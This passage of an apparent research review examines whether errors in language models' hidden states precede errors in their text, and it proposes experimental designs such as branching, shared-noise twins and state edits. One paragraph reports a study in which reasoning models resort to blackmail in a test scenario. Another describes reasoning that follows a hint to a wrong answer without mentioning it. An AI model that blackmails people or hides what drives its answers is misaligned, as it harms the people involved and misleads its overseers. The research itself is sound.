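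The adapted probes flagged many more tokens, but mostly long before the loop, and they gave a first warning in hardly any additional responses. On Apertus, they flagged tokens at a higher rate a thousand tokens before a loop began than at any of the first 2,048 positions of healthy responses. De Negri and colleagues suggest that these probes predict early on that the response will fail. On Llama, healthy responses reached the same rate if they ran long enough, so the flags there may partly track length.

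On Mistral, the probes worked as detectors, but they flagged no more tokens just before a loop than earlier on. One reason may be that Mistral's loops start sooner, which leaves less text in which a warning could appear. The length rule fires at token 4,096, which was 3,688 tokens after the median onset, so the median loop began around token 408. The same subtraction gives about 820 for Apertus and 1,138 for Llama. The median alarm came 108 tokens after the onset, which may still have been before any visible repetition in loops with a long cycle.

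The warnings also depended on the kind of prompt. On programming and medical prompts from sources absent from the probes' training data, the frozen probes still raised alarms on almost every loop in Llama and Mistral, but only 20% of the first alarms in Llama and 12% in Mistral came early. The adapted probes did better and warned before almost all of the 24 Apertus loops in that set.

Labeling errors can also create false warnings. Among 139 Apertus loops, Claude and the reviewer placed the onset at least 256 tokens apart in 13. In ten of those, Claude's label was 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, so an alarm raised inside the loop but before the labeled onset would count as a warning. On Apertus, correcting the labels lowered the share of the warning window that monitors flagged by up to 5 percentage points in the main test set and up to 12 in the other.

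None of this shows that the model's state went wrong before its output did. The probes predict a future event rather than decode a fact about the world, so their readings can't be checked against a true state. The model also wrote the text that precedes the onset, and that text may already have been going wrong in ways the labels don't capture, as may have happened before GPT-2's loops in Chiang and Chen's experiments.

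The comparison with simple rules doesn't settle this either. The prefix fully determines the hidden states, so a classifier trained on the text might give the same warnings. For comparison, De Negri and colleagues tested only text rules without trained weights. Length is also a concern, because on Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after the point where a healthy response would have ended.

De Negri and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance and report when alarms occur relative to the onset. They compare the problem to one in medicine. A widely used model for predicting sepsis had an AUROC of 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 on those made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of it. Much of the model's apparent ability to predict sepsis came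 from data recorded after the illness, or the doctors' response to it, had begun.

A long lead time is also hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. Duan and colleagues, whose work De Negri and colleagues review, reported warnings 1,306 to 1,872 tokens before repetition began in reasoning models. But their monitor raised alarms on 24% to 34% of the responses without loops, and a monitor with that many false alarms will sometimes give an early warning by chance.

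#### An index that rises in every run

*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) claims more generally that a model's hidden state drifts before its text becomes incoherent or repetitive. The paper notes that "fatigue" is an analogy. Its index combines three signals: falling attention to the prompt, the distance of the current state from the state at the last prompt token, and output entropy outside a normal range.

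Marwah and colleagues' experiments don't test whether internal errors precede output errors. They computed the index for 27,405 texts of up to 120 tokens, written by the model OPT-2.7B, and compared it with the share of repeated text. The correlation was 0.82 to 0.86 over the whole text, but only 0.38 to 0.43 over the first 20 tokens. They say they did not design the index to give strong early warnings.

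On average, the index jumps within the first five tokens and keeps rising, so it will be high before almost any later failure, whether or not the two are related. Output entropy also makes up 35% of its weight, so a rise in the index may reflect a change in the output rather than an earlier internal change.

### States read on text with planted errors

When researchers plant an error, they know exactly where it begins. But this design rules out early warning, because the altered text and the original share every token before the error, and the model computes identical states for both up to that point. Any probe that reads only those states has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

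To train and test a supervised probe, Cao and colleagues took positions from 800 recorded games of Othello and replaced the next move with a randomly chosen illegal one. The probe read Othello-GPT's state after layer 5, at the move itself, and separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94.

They also built a detector that needs no labeled examples. It measures how far the state moves from one turn to the next, $d_t = \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert$, and standardizes this distance against legal games at the same turn. Writing $g_t$ for the standardized distance with its sign reversed, so that short steps score high, the detector computes

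$$S_t = \sqrt{2}\,(\bar g_{\text{after}} - \bar g_{\text{before}})$$

where $\bar g_{\text{after}}$ is the average of $g_t$ to $g_{t+3}$ and $\bar g_{\text{before}}$ the average of $g_{t-4}$ to $g_{t-1}$. It compares the steps at the move and the next three turns with the steps at the four turns before. The earlier steps are the same whether the planted move is legal or illegal, so the whole difference comes from the move and what follows it.

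This detector had an AUROC of about 0.68. It did better on non-capturing moves to an empty square (0.76) than on moves to an occupied square (0.60). At the threshold that Cao and colleagues chose, it also flagged 37% of legal substitute moves. The AUROC rose to about 0.75 with the step length computed in the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each state as a combination of a few learned directions.

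Cao and colleagues left the rest of the recorded game unchanged after the planted move, although some later moves might no longer be legal on the changed board. The score at the planted move therefore mixes the response to that move with the response to the next three. Their controls, which substituted other legal moves, have the same problem, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But the detector can't run at the moment of the move, because it needs the next three turns.

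It is also unclear what these probes detect. Othello-GPT gives illegal moves very little probability, so a randomly chosen illegal move will almost always have a high surprisal. The model's output just before the move should therefore separate legal from illegal moves almost perfectly, and the later state may partly reflect this surprisal. The model's own illegal moves are probably harder to detect, since it must have given at least some of them a substantial probability. Cao and colleagues motivate their detector with the model's own errors, but these tests use only planted ones.

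Goel and colleagues used templates to write both the correct and the corrupted steps of their arithmetic chains. They ran their probes on the context after the planted error but before the model's final answer, so the probes detected the planted error rather than predicting it. In six example traces from a Qwen model, the probe's score for corrupted chains crossed the threshold once the wrong value was in the text and stayed above it. The score came from a running average of all states so far, so it could have stayed high even if later states had returned to normal.

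Some of this detection requires very little computation by the model. At the embedding layer, before any attention, a probe had an AUROC of about 0.91 using the average of the token vectors, which depends only on which tokens are in the text. The deeper layers add something, since a probe on the best of them exceeded 0.98, and a probe trained on four types of error still detected a fifth with an AUROC of at least 0.91.

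The final answer was the only event these readings could have predicted, but among corrupted chains, the AUROC for predicting whether the planted value would make the answer wrong was near chance, at 0.47 to 0.53. Neither the highest score in a chain nor the share of steps above the threshold did better. The planted value could spoil only answers that the model would otherwise have got right, which were 23% to 31% of chains without thinking mode, so the estimates rest on few failures. Replacing the wrong value reduced the share of chains in which the probe fired from 96–100% to 32–39%, but did not improve the answers.

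### What the probes add

Two studies tested how much information internal signals add beyond what the output or the text already contains, but neither measured this before an error began.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* compared hidden states with a strong baseline that used the model's answer, its wording and format, the prompt, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated samples. In one task, the models had to recall the identifiers of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an error meant giving an identifier that doesn't exist. Hidden states improved the AUROC by only about 0.004, partly because the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for one of the models.

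On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B usually explained its choice, and its gain from adding hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the baseline included the full explanation. The gain hardly changed for Qwen2.5-7B, which mostly answered with a single letter. Removing the probabilities and repeated samples from the baseline made the hidden states seem more valuable, although the combined detector got worse. A study that compares a probe with a weak output measure will therefore tend to exaggerate what the probe adds.

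The probes in this study read the identifier tokens or the answer letter, so the possible error was already in the input. The gains of 0.004 and 0.039 apply to detection, and gains for early warning could be larger or smaller.

In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura tested probes meant to detect whether an answer agrees with a retrieved document. The probes used the model's internal states as it read correct and false answers written by others. A probe that compares the answer with the document should fail when the document is missing, so Magata and Shimomura repeated the test with only the answer, without the question or document.

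On long financial documents, the probe had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.97 when given the full input. Chance on this measure is the share of false answers in the data. Given only the answer, the probe kept 80.6% of its improvement over chance. If chance were 0.50, for example, it would score about 0.88 without the document. On another set, whose false answers were written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the document made almost no difference. The effect was much weaker on TruthfulQA, a set of short answers written by people.

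The control tests suggest that this signal came from the natural wording of the answers rather than a fault in the procedure. In a lead-lag study, such a probe would respond as soon as the reference text began to sound like a false answer, so the researcher might record an internal error even if the model had represented the document correctly.

### Comparison of the designs

| Study | Who wrote the text | Where the state was read | Output error | What the design supports |
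|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* | Researchers (the prompt) | Before the first solution step | Mistakes in the solution | Prediction of failure, without timing |
| Di Cicco | Researchers (the prompt) | Last prompt token | Program fails its tests | Prediction of failure for a task, without timing |
| Singh | The model, replayed | Last prompt token and last answer token | Too little overlap with the correct answer | Prediction before the answer, detection after it |
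| *Probing for Arithmetic Errors* | Researchers for single sums, the model for longer solutions | Equals sign | Wrong first digit | A lead of one token |
| De Negri and colleagues | The model | Every token | Repetition loop with a marked onset | Early warning of most loops in two of three models, without a cause |
| Marwah and colleagues | The model | Every token | Share of repeated text | An association with repetition, without an order |
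| Cao and colleagues | Recorded games with a planted move | The planted move, and up to three turns later | Planted illegal move | Detection |
| Goel and colleagues | Templates with a planted value | The context before the answer | Planted value, and wrong final answer | Detection of the planted value, no prediction of the answer |
| *Detecting Errors* | The model | Identifier or answer letter | Nonexistent identifier or wrong choice | Detection, with a small gain over the output |
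| Magata and Shimomura | People or another model | The supplied answer | Answer labeled false | Detection, mostly from the answer's wording |

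## Experimental designs that separate the two directions

Goel et al. and Cao et al. planted errors in their texts but did not sort the results by whether the model's internal state was already wrong just before the planted error. A study that sorts its results this way can estimate the effect of a false token separately from the effect of an earlier internal error.

### Crossed token substitution

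The researcher collects prefixes that end in "The coin is in box". In half of them the probe decodes the true box, and in the other half it decodes a wrong one. The researcher continues each prefix in two ways, once with the true number and once with a false one, and adds the same neutral sentence after both. The researcher reads the probe at the end of that sentence, because at the number itself the probe might simply decode the number in the input.

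The table gives invented results, as the share of cases in which the later reading is wrong.

| Reading before the number | True number | False number |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 4% | 30% |
| Wrong | 35% | 85% |

The false number raises the error rate by 26 points when the earlier reading was right and by 50 points when it was wrong. The error rate is also higher after a wrong reading than after a right one, by 31 points if the true number follows and by 55 points if a false one does. Only the effect of the number is clearly causal, since the researcher chose the numbers but not the states. The stories in prefixes with wrong readings are probably longer or more confusing, which could itself cause later errors.

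In both rows, the false number multiplies the odds of an error by about ten. Whether it does more harm when the state is already wrong depends on the scale used to measure harm.

A simple comparison in free-running text would exaggerate the number's effect on the later reading. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the reading is wrong in 10% of prefixes, and that the model writes a false number 5% of the time after a right reading and 60% of the time after a wrong one. The later reading would be wrong 61% of the time after a false number and 5% of the time after a true one. That gap of 56 points is twice the number's average effect over the same prefixes, which is 28 points, because more than half of the false numbers follow states that were already wrong.

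A false number might also do harm just by being surprising. Drawing it from the model's own distribution, restricted to false numbers, avoids the most implausible choices, but it can still be more surprising than the true number. If the model gives the true number a probability of 0.96 and a false one 0.02, their surprisals are 0.04 and 3.9 nats. The researcher therefore also needs prefixes where the two probabilities are similar, and the estimate then applies only to cases where the model didn't strongly favor either number. A third continuation, with the word "two" in place of the digit, can also help because it is true but unexpected, so any harm it does can't come from falsehood.

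Some evidence suggests that a replacement's effect depends on where it comes from. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models in a scenario where the models sometimes resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences into the models' reasoning that expressed things such as doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or copied from other reasoning traces barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that the model itself produced at that point, selected for the same meaning, had much larger effects. The handwritten and copied sentences had no visible effect even on the text right around them in 24% to 28% of cases, compared with 11% for the model's own sentences.

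A study that plants arbitrary false tokens may therefore underestimate feedback. But the resampled sentences also fitted the details of the situation, so their content may have mattered more than their source.

Crossed substitution holds the prefix fixed and estimates how one token affects later states. It does not explain why the model would have written a false number.

### Branching from one prefix

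In branching, the researcher stops at one prefix and samples many continuations from it. The continuations all start from the same hidden state, so only the random draws can make them differ. In the coin example, some continuations would begin with the true number and others with a false one. Comparing later representation errors between the two groups gives the effect of a false number, relative to the true one, for this prefix. The random draw provides the outside input needed to measure feedback.

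Branching can also help to date a failure. Let $f_t$ be the chance that the story ends with the wrong location, given the text up to position $t$. The share of continuations that end this way is an estimate of it. Since the draws follow the model's probabilities,

$$f_t = \sum_w p_t(w)\, f_{t+1}(w)$$

where $f_{t+1}(w)$ is the chance of failure once token $w$ has been added. Suppose that chance is 90% after either false number and 20% after the true one. Just before the number it is then $0.65 \times 0.90 + 0.35 \times 0.20$, or about 66%. If it was 10% at the start of the story, most of the rise came before the first false statement, and drawing "3" added only 24 points. The researcher can check whether the probe went wrong where the chance of failure rose. A match would be evidence for "state first", but a confusing move could have caused both changes.

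#### Forking Paths Analysis

Forking Paths Analysis branches at every token of an answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 answer questions by greedy decoding. At each token they took up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations from each, and had a second model extract the final answers. They then searched for points where the distribution of answers changed suddenly.

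In one question about an actress, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the model wrote "Mia" at token 34 and the distribution of final answers collapsed to a wrong one, Mia Sara. Sudden changes occurred in 63% of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% of answers to general-knowledge questions, and none of the answers to CoinFlip, a simple yes-or-no puzzle. In most answers without such a change, the model had been confident in one outcome throughout. A coin task that is too easy would therefore produce no sudden changes to study.

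The formula in that paper, as written, also weights each sampled continuation by its probability. Sampling already favors likely continuations, so a lead-lag study should use a plain average over the samples.

The method uses about a million tokens per answer. Even with 30 samples, a share near 50% has a standard error of 9 points, and the difference between two neighboring positions has a standard error of 13 points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two models with 8 billion parameters, using 200 samples for most questions and 1,000 for a few. Most of the apparent fluctuation disappeared, leaving long stable stretches and a few sharp changes. The noise fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as expected if the samples are independent.

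*Forking Fast* also introduces a smoothing method that pools neighboring positions between the detected changes. With 5 to 30 samples per position, smoothed estimates were as accurate as unsmoothed estimates from three to five times as many samples, but they were slightly less accurate than the raw data at the largest changes. Increasing the distance between branching points from 4 to 16 tokens more than doubled the error near sharp changes. A lead-lag study needs the timing of those changes, so near a suspected onset it should branch at every token and use the raw shares.

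#### Branching combined with hidden states

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, combined branching with changes to the hidden states of Llama-3.2 3B. To steer the model towards a particular answer, they used the difference between its average hidden state over 500 generations that ended in that answer and its average over 500 that didn't. They added this steering vector to a fixed response, one position at a time, and sampled ten continuations each time. They then measured how much the steering increased the share of continuations that reached the chosen answer.

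In a problem about the sale of a book, the model answered that the seller made a 3% loss, when the correct answer was a 3% profit. Steering it towards the correct answer worked fairly well until it wrote the word "loss" at token 114, and hardly at all after that. Across the positions in this answer, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the chance of reaching the correct answer without steering, both on a log scale. The steering study covered only four examples.

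The result suggests that a state edit can't easily overcome text that has already committed to an answer. But Zur and colleagues added the vector again at every token the model generated, so their design can't separate the edit's direct effect on later states from its effect through the new text.

### Twin runs with shared noise

Branching compares groups of runs. To compare a single run with an altered twin, the researcher also has to keep the luck of the draw the same. The sampler that Chatzi and colleagues use, known as the Gumbel-max construction, makes this possible. The noise value for each token $w$ is $g_w = -\log(-\log U_w)$, where $U_w$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the token with the highest total wins:

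$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_w \big[\log p_t(w) + g_w\big]$$

This returns every token with the right probability. The total for token $w$ is below $z$ with probability $\exp(-p_t(w)\,e^{-z})$, and $w$ wins if every other total is lower than its own. Averaging over the possible values of the winning total gives

$$P(w \text{ wins}) = \int p_t(w)\, e^{-z} \prod_v \exp\!\big(-p_t(v)\,e^{-z}\big)\, dz = p_t(w)\int e^{-z}\exp(-e^{-z})\, dz = p_t(w)$$

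The product runs over the whole vocabulary and simplifies because the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the researcher changes an earlier token, which raises the probability of "3" at position 40 from 0.60 to 0.80. Both runs use the same noise.

| Number | Noise | Original probability | Original total | Twin probability | Twin total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | −2.60 | 0.05 | −2.60 |
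| 2 | 1.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.31 | 0.80 | −0.02 |

The original run writes "2" and the twin writes "3". The noise is identical, so the twin's false statement comes from the changed probabilities.

Chatzi and colleagues implement this by saving the state of the random number generator at each step. After changing a token, they regenerate the rest with the saved noise. In tests with 2,000 prompts on two 8-billion-parameter models, the regenerated text was closer to the original than text regenerated with new noise. In one story, changing the name of a ship's captain from Lyra to Maeve left the next few sentences almost unchanged but led to a different ending.

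#### The added assumption

Claims about a single run depend on the sampler. Gumbel noise has counterfactual stability, which means the twin keeps the original token unless the probability of some other token has grown by a larger factor. A sampler that uses one random number per draw can break this rule. The earlier sampler returned "2" for numbers between 0.05 and 0.40. Suppose it drew 0.39, and in the twin the probabilities of "1", "2" and "3" change from 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60 to 0.01, 0.37 and 0.62. The range for "2" now ends at 0.38, so the twin writes "3". A Gumbel sampler that had drawn "2" would have kept it, because the probability of "2" grew by the largest factor.

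The two samplers give the same probabilities in every situation, so generated text cannot show which one describes the "real" twin. Chatzi and colleagues note that, even with Gumbel noise, the usual shortcut of sampling from only the most likely tokens can break the stability property. Anyone who claims that "this run failed because of that token" therefore needs to specify the sampler.

Comparing averages doesn't require the assumption. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) used shared noise to compare different models. They prove that sharing noise leaves the average difference in scores unchanged and lowers the variance of the difference if the two runs tend to succeed and fail together. On benchmarks, they reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples than with independent noise. For example, if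 30% of runs fail in each arm of a coin study and the failures correlate at 0.6, sharing the noise cuts the number of runs needed by 60%.

#### Twins that drift apart

If the twin uses one more word than the original, the saved noise for position 50 will apply to a different part of the sentence. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) describes a sampler that keeps much of the noise from one position to the next, which should reduce this problem.

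A change in what a token means is harder to deal with. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a player meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. In the altered game the player meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Shared noise makes option 2 more likely in the twin, although a cautious player would choose something else. In the coin game, changing a move can make "2" false where it had been true, and the saved noise would still favor "2". Changing only a statement avoids this, because the coin stays where it was.

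Researchers who didn't save the noise can draw new noise that would have produced the same text. The exact method draws the winning total first and then gives every other token a total below it. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version to produce improved essays that stay close to a student's original. This version always puts the winning total above the highest log-probability, but in the coin example real sampling would put it below that about 19% of the time. It therefore suits rewriting essays but doesn't accurately reconstruct the original draws.

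### Editing the state and then releasing the text

None of the designs so far tests whether a wrong state causes a false statement. To test this, the researcher has to edit the hidden state at one position and layer, after the last move and before the next number, so that the probe decodes box 3 instead of box 2 while the text stays the same. If the probability error at the next number rises, the edited state caused the increase.

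To see how the error then spreads, the researcher continues in two ways. In the first run the later tokens are those of the original text, which gives the direct effect on later states. In the second the model writes its own text, which gives the total effect. Let $s$ be the original state and $s'$ the edited one, $x(s)$ the text that follows, and $Y$ the later representation error. Then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,Y(s',x(s')) - \mathbb{E}\,Y(s,x(s))}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,Y(s',x(s)) - \mathbb{E}\,Y(s,x(s))}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,Y(s',x(s')) - \mathbb{E}\,Y(s',x(s))}_{\text{through the text}}$$

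In the linear model with feedback, the direct effect after $k$ tokens is $a^k$ and the total effect is $\varphi^k$.

| Tokens after the edit | Direct effect | Total effect | Share passing through the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 76% |

Most of the later damage passes through the text, even though it began with an internal error.

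When the state and the text interact, the split between direct and text-mediated effects depends on which number is held in place. Suppose the four cells of the two-by-two table came from edited states, and the edit always turned the true number into a false one. The total effect would be 81 points, from 4% to 85%. Of those points, 31 are direct and 50 pass through the text if the true number is held in place, but 55 are direct and 26 pass through the text if the false number is. Both splits are valid, so a study should report both.

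The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. Editing the top layer's output should have a direct effect of exactly zero on later states, which is a useful check on the code. Edits can also change more than the researcher intended. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, edits to a model's representation of gender also changed unrelated text. A random edit of the same size at the same positions gives some idea of how much damage comes from disturbing the state at all.

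#### Two related experiments on text

Chatzi and colleagues measured direct and total effects by changing tokens instead of states. They had Llama 3 8B invent 114 census records, then changed the sex in each and compared the incomes. For the direct effect, they kept everything between the sex and income entries fixed. For the total effect, they let the model rewrite it. In both cases, most incomes stayed the same or fell when the sex changed from male to female, and stayed the same or rose when it changed from female to male. The total effect varied more. The original records did not show the effect, because men and women had the same median income in them.

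Macar and colleagues isolated the influence that a hint has through the reasoning text. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and collected reasoning that ended in that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning, and sampled 100 new endings. The hint could therefore affect the new endings only through the text they had kept. Across 40 questions, the share of endings with the hinted answer rose gradually as they kept more of the reasoning.

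The size of that influence is uncertain, because the researchers chose reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer. Reasoning that reached the same answer without a hint would probably also push a model towards it. Transplanting some of this unhinted reasoning as well would show how much the hint added.

### The first error as a hazard

Editing states requires access to the model's internals during generation. A researcher who has only recorded runs can still remove feedback from false statements by stopping at the first one. At each statement, the analysis includes only runs with no false statement so far, and asks whether the probe's reading predicts a false one next. The chance of a first error at this point is called the hazard. For statement $j$, with $b_j = 1$ if the probe was wrong at a fixed point before it, a simple model is

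$$\log\frac{h_j}{1-h_j} = \alpha_j + \beta\, b_j$$

Each statement has its own baseline $\alpha_j$, so a general rise in errors over the story doesn't count as an effect of the probe. Since no run contains a false statement yet, a positive $\beta$ can't come from the model reading its own false statements.

If the program samples directly from the model's distribution, the hazard for a given prefix is exactly its probability error, so we can measure it without waiting for errors to occur. Using this value instead of a yes-or-no outcome removes the sampling noise and makes better use of stories in which errors are rare. We have to read the probe at least one token before the state that produces the number, because the output probabilities at that state already determine the hazard.

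#### Selection among the survivors

As with Cao and colleagues' legal games, the runs that remain error-free come increasingly from the easier stories. Suppose half the stories are hard, with a 20% risk of error at each statement, and half are easy, with a 2% risk. The average risk at the first statement is 11%. After five statements, hard stories make up only 27% of the error-free runs, and the average risk among those runs has fallen to about 7%, although the risk hasn't changed in any story.

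The same selection weakens the probe's apparent effect. Suppose half of the wrong readings come from real internal errors, which give a 60% risk of a false statement, and the other half are misreadings by the probe, with a 2% risk. The hazard after a wrong reading is 31%. If the same conditions last until the next statement, the hazard among the survivors falls to 19%, because most of the cases with real errors have already produced a false statement and left the sample.

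This can be corrected because the probability error is known at every statement. The researcher weights each surviving run by

$$w = \prod_{i<j} \frac{1}{1-q_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the probability error at statement $i$. A hard story that survived five statements at 20% risk gets a weight of about 3, which restores the original balance. Another way is to have the program redraw every false number until the model produces a true one. No story is then lost, but the true statements may repair the state, as they do in reference text.

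Whichever method the researcher uses, the analysis can't measure how a false statement affects later states. A positive $\beta$ doesn't establish cause either, since a difficult story can independently cause errors in both the probe's prediction and the output.

The Forking Paths paper also contains a survival analysis, but of a different event. It counts a hazard where the model might have drawn a token that would have greatly changed the distribution of final answers. At the paper's main threshold, an average answer had a 13% to 33% chance of reaching its end without such a draw, depending on the task. The figure for CoinFlip was 20%, although none of its answers contained a sudden change along the path the model actually took. Small risks add up over a long text, so a 1% risk at each of 200 tokens leaves only a 13% chance of avoiding every such draw.

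(The printed formula for survival is one minus the product of the hazards. The usual one, the product of one minus each hazard, fits their falling curves better.)

### Controls for the probe and the text

A probe's early reading may reflect only what is obvious from the text. One control is to train a probe on the states of a second model reading the same text. The second model didn't produce the text, so its states can't contain anything specific to the first model's processing.

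Zur and colleagues compared probes on two models' states for ten algebra problems. A linear probe on Llama's states predicted the distribution of Llama's final answers with a KL loss of 0.11 (lower is better). A probe on the states of Gemma-2 2B, which read the same tokens, had a loss of 0.19. Always predicting the most common answer gave a loss of 0.85. The Gemma probe therefore achieved most of the Llama probe's improvement over that baseline, even though Gemma had only read the text.

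The remaining gap is hard to interpret because Gemma is smaller than Llama and may understand the problems less well. The probes were also tested on held-out tokens that apparently came from the same answers used in training. Since the distribution of final answers stays nearly constant over long stretches, each test token was probably close to training tokens with almost the same correct output. Holding out whole problems would be a stronger test.

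A predictor that reads only the text is a more direct control. Researchers should give it the same window and training examples as the probe, and should try at least one trained classifier as well as simple rules. If it predicts errors as well as the probe does, reading the internal states adds little to a monitor, though the states may still cause the errors.

Each failure also needs to be compared with the same point in another story, after the same number of moves since the last statement. This comparison would remove the apparent lead in the earlier example of two independent rising trends.

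Researchers who use both the model's own text and reference text should fit a separate probe for each, with the same amount of training data. Testing each probe on both kinds of text shows how much accuracy depends on the source. Researchers should also check that the rate of misreadings at easy positions, such as just after the first move, is similar in the two kinds of text.

### A protocol for the coin task

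Several of these problems become simpler if a program writes the moves and the model writes only the number in each statement. A false statement then never changes the coin's true location, and twin runs stay aligned.

1. Generate stories with three boxes, twelve moves and a statement after every second move. Use a pilot study to adjust the difficulty until about one statement in ten is false. About half of the stories will then reach the end without a false statement.
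2. Fit probes on separate stories, one set with the model's own statements and one with true statements throughout. Measure how often each probe misreads easy positions.
3. Fix the position convention, the probe's layer, the reading points and all thresholds before looking at the main results.
4. Sample 2,000 stories at temperature 1, without removing unlikely tokens. Save the tokens, the probabilities and the noise, then replay the text to record the hidden states.
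5. Fit the hazard model to statements with no earlier error, with and without the survival weights. Compare the probe with a text-only predictor and with a second model.
6. Choose 200 prefixes with right readings and 200 with wrong ones, matched by statement number. Run the crossed substitution on all of them, with the word "two" (or its equivalent) as the surprising but true continuation. If the results resembled the invented table, the 26-point effect would have a standard error of about 3.5 points.
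7. At the same prefixes, edit the state after the last move. Record the probability error at the next number, then measure later representation errors with the text fixed and with it released. Use shared noise for the released runs, and repeat the procedure with random edits of the same size.

Steps 6 and 7 measure the two directions separately. If editing the state raises the probability error while the text stays the same, internal errors can cause false statements. If a false number raises the later error rate when the earlier reading was right, false statements can cause internal errors. Both may happen in the same model, so the study should report the size of each effect with its uncertainty. That uncertainty should be calculated over whole stories, because statements in the same story aren't independent.

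Researchers should also report who wrote each part of the text, which sampler the program used, where they read the probe and how often it misread easy positions. They should state how many stories selection removed at each statement and give lead times in both tokens and statements. If they publish the saved tokens and noise, others can recompute the results under a different convention.
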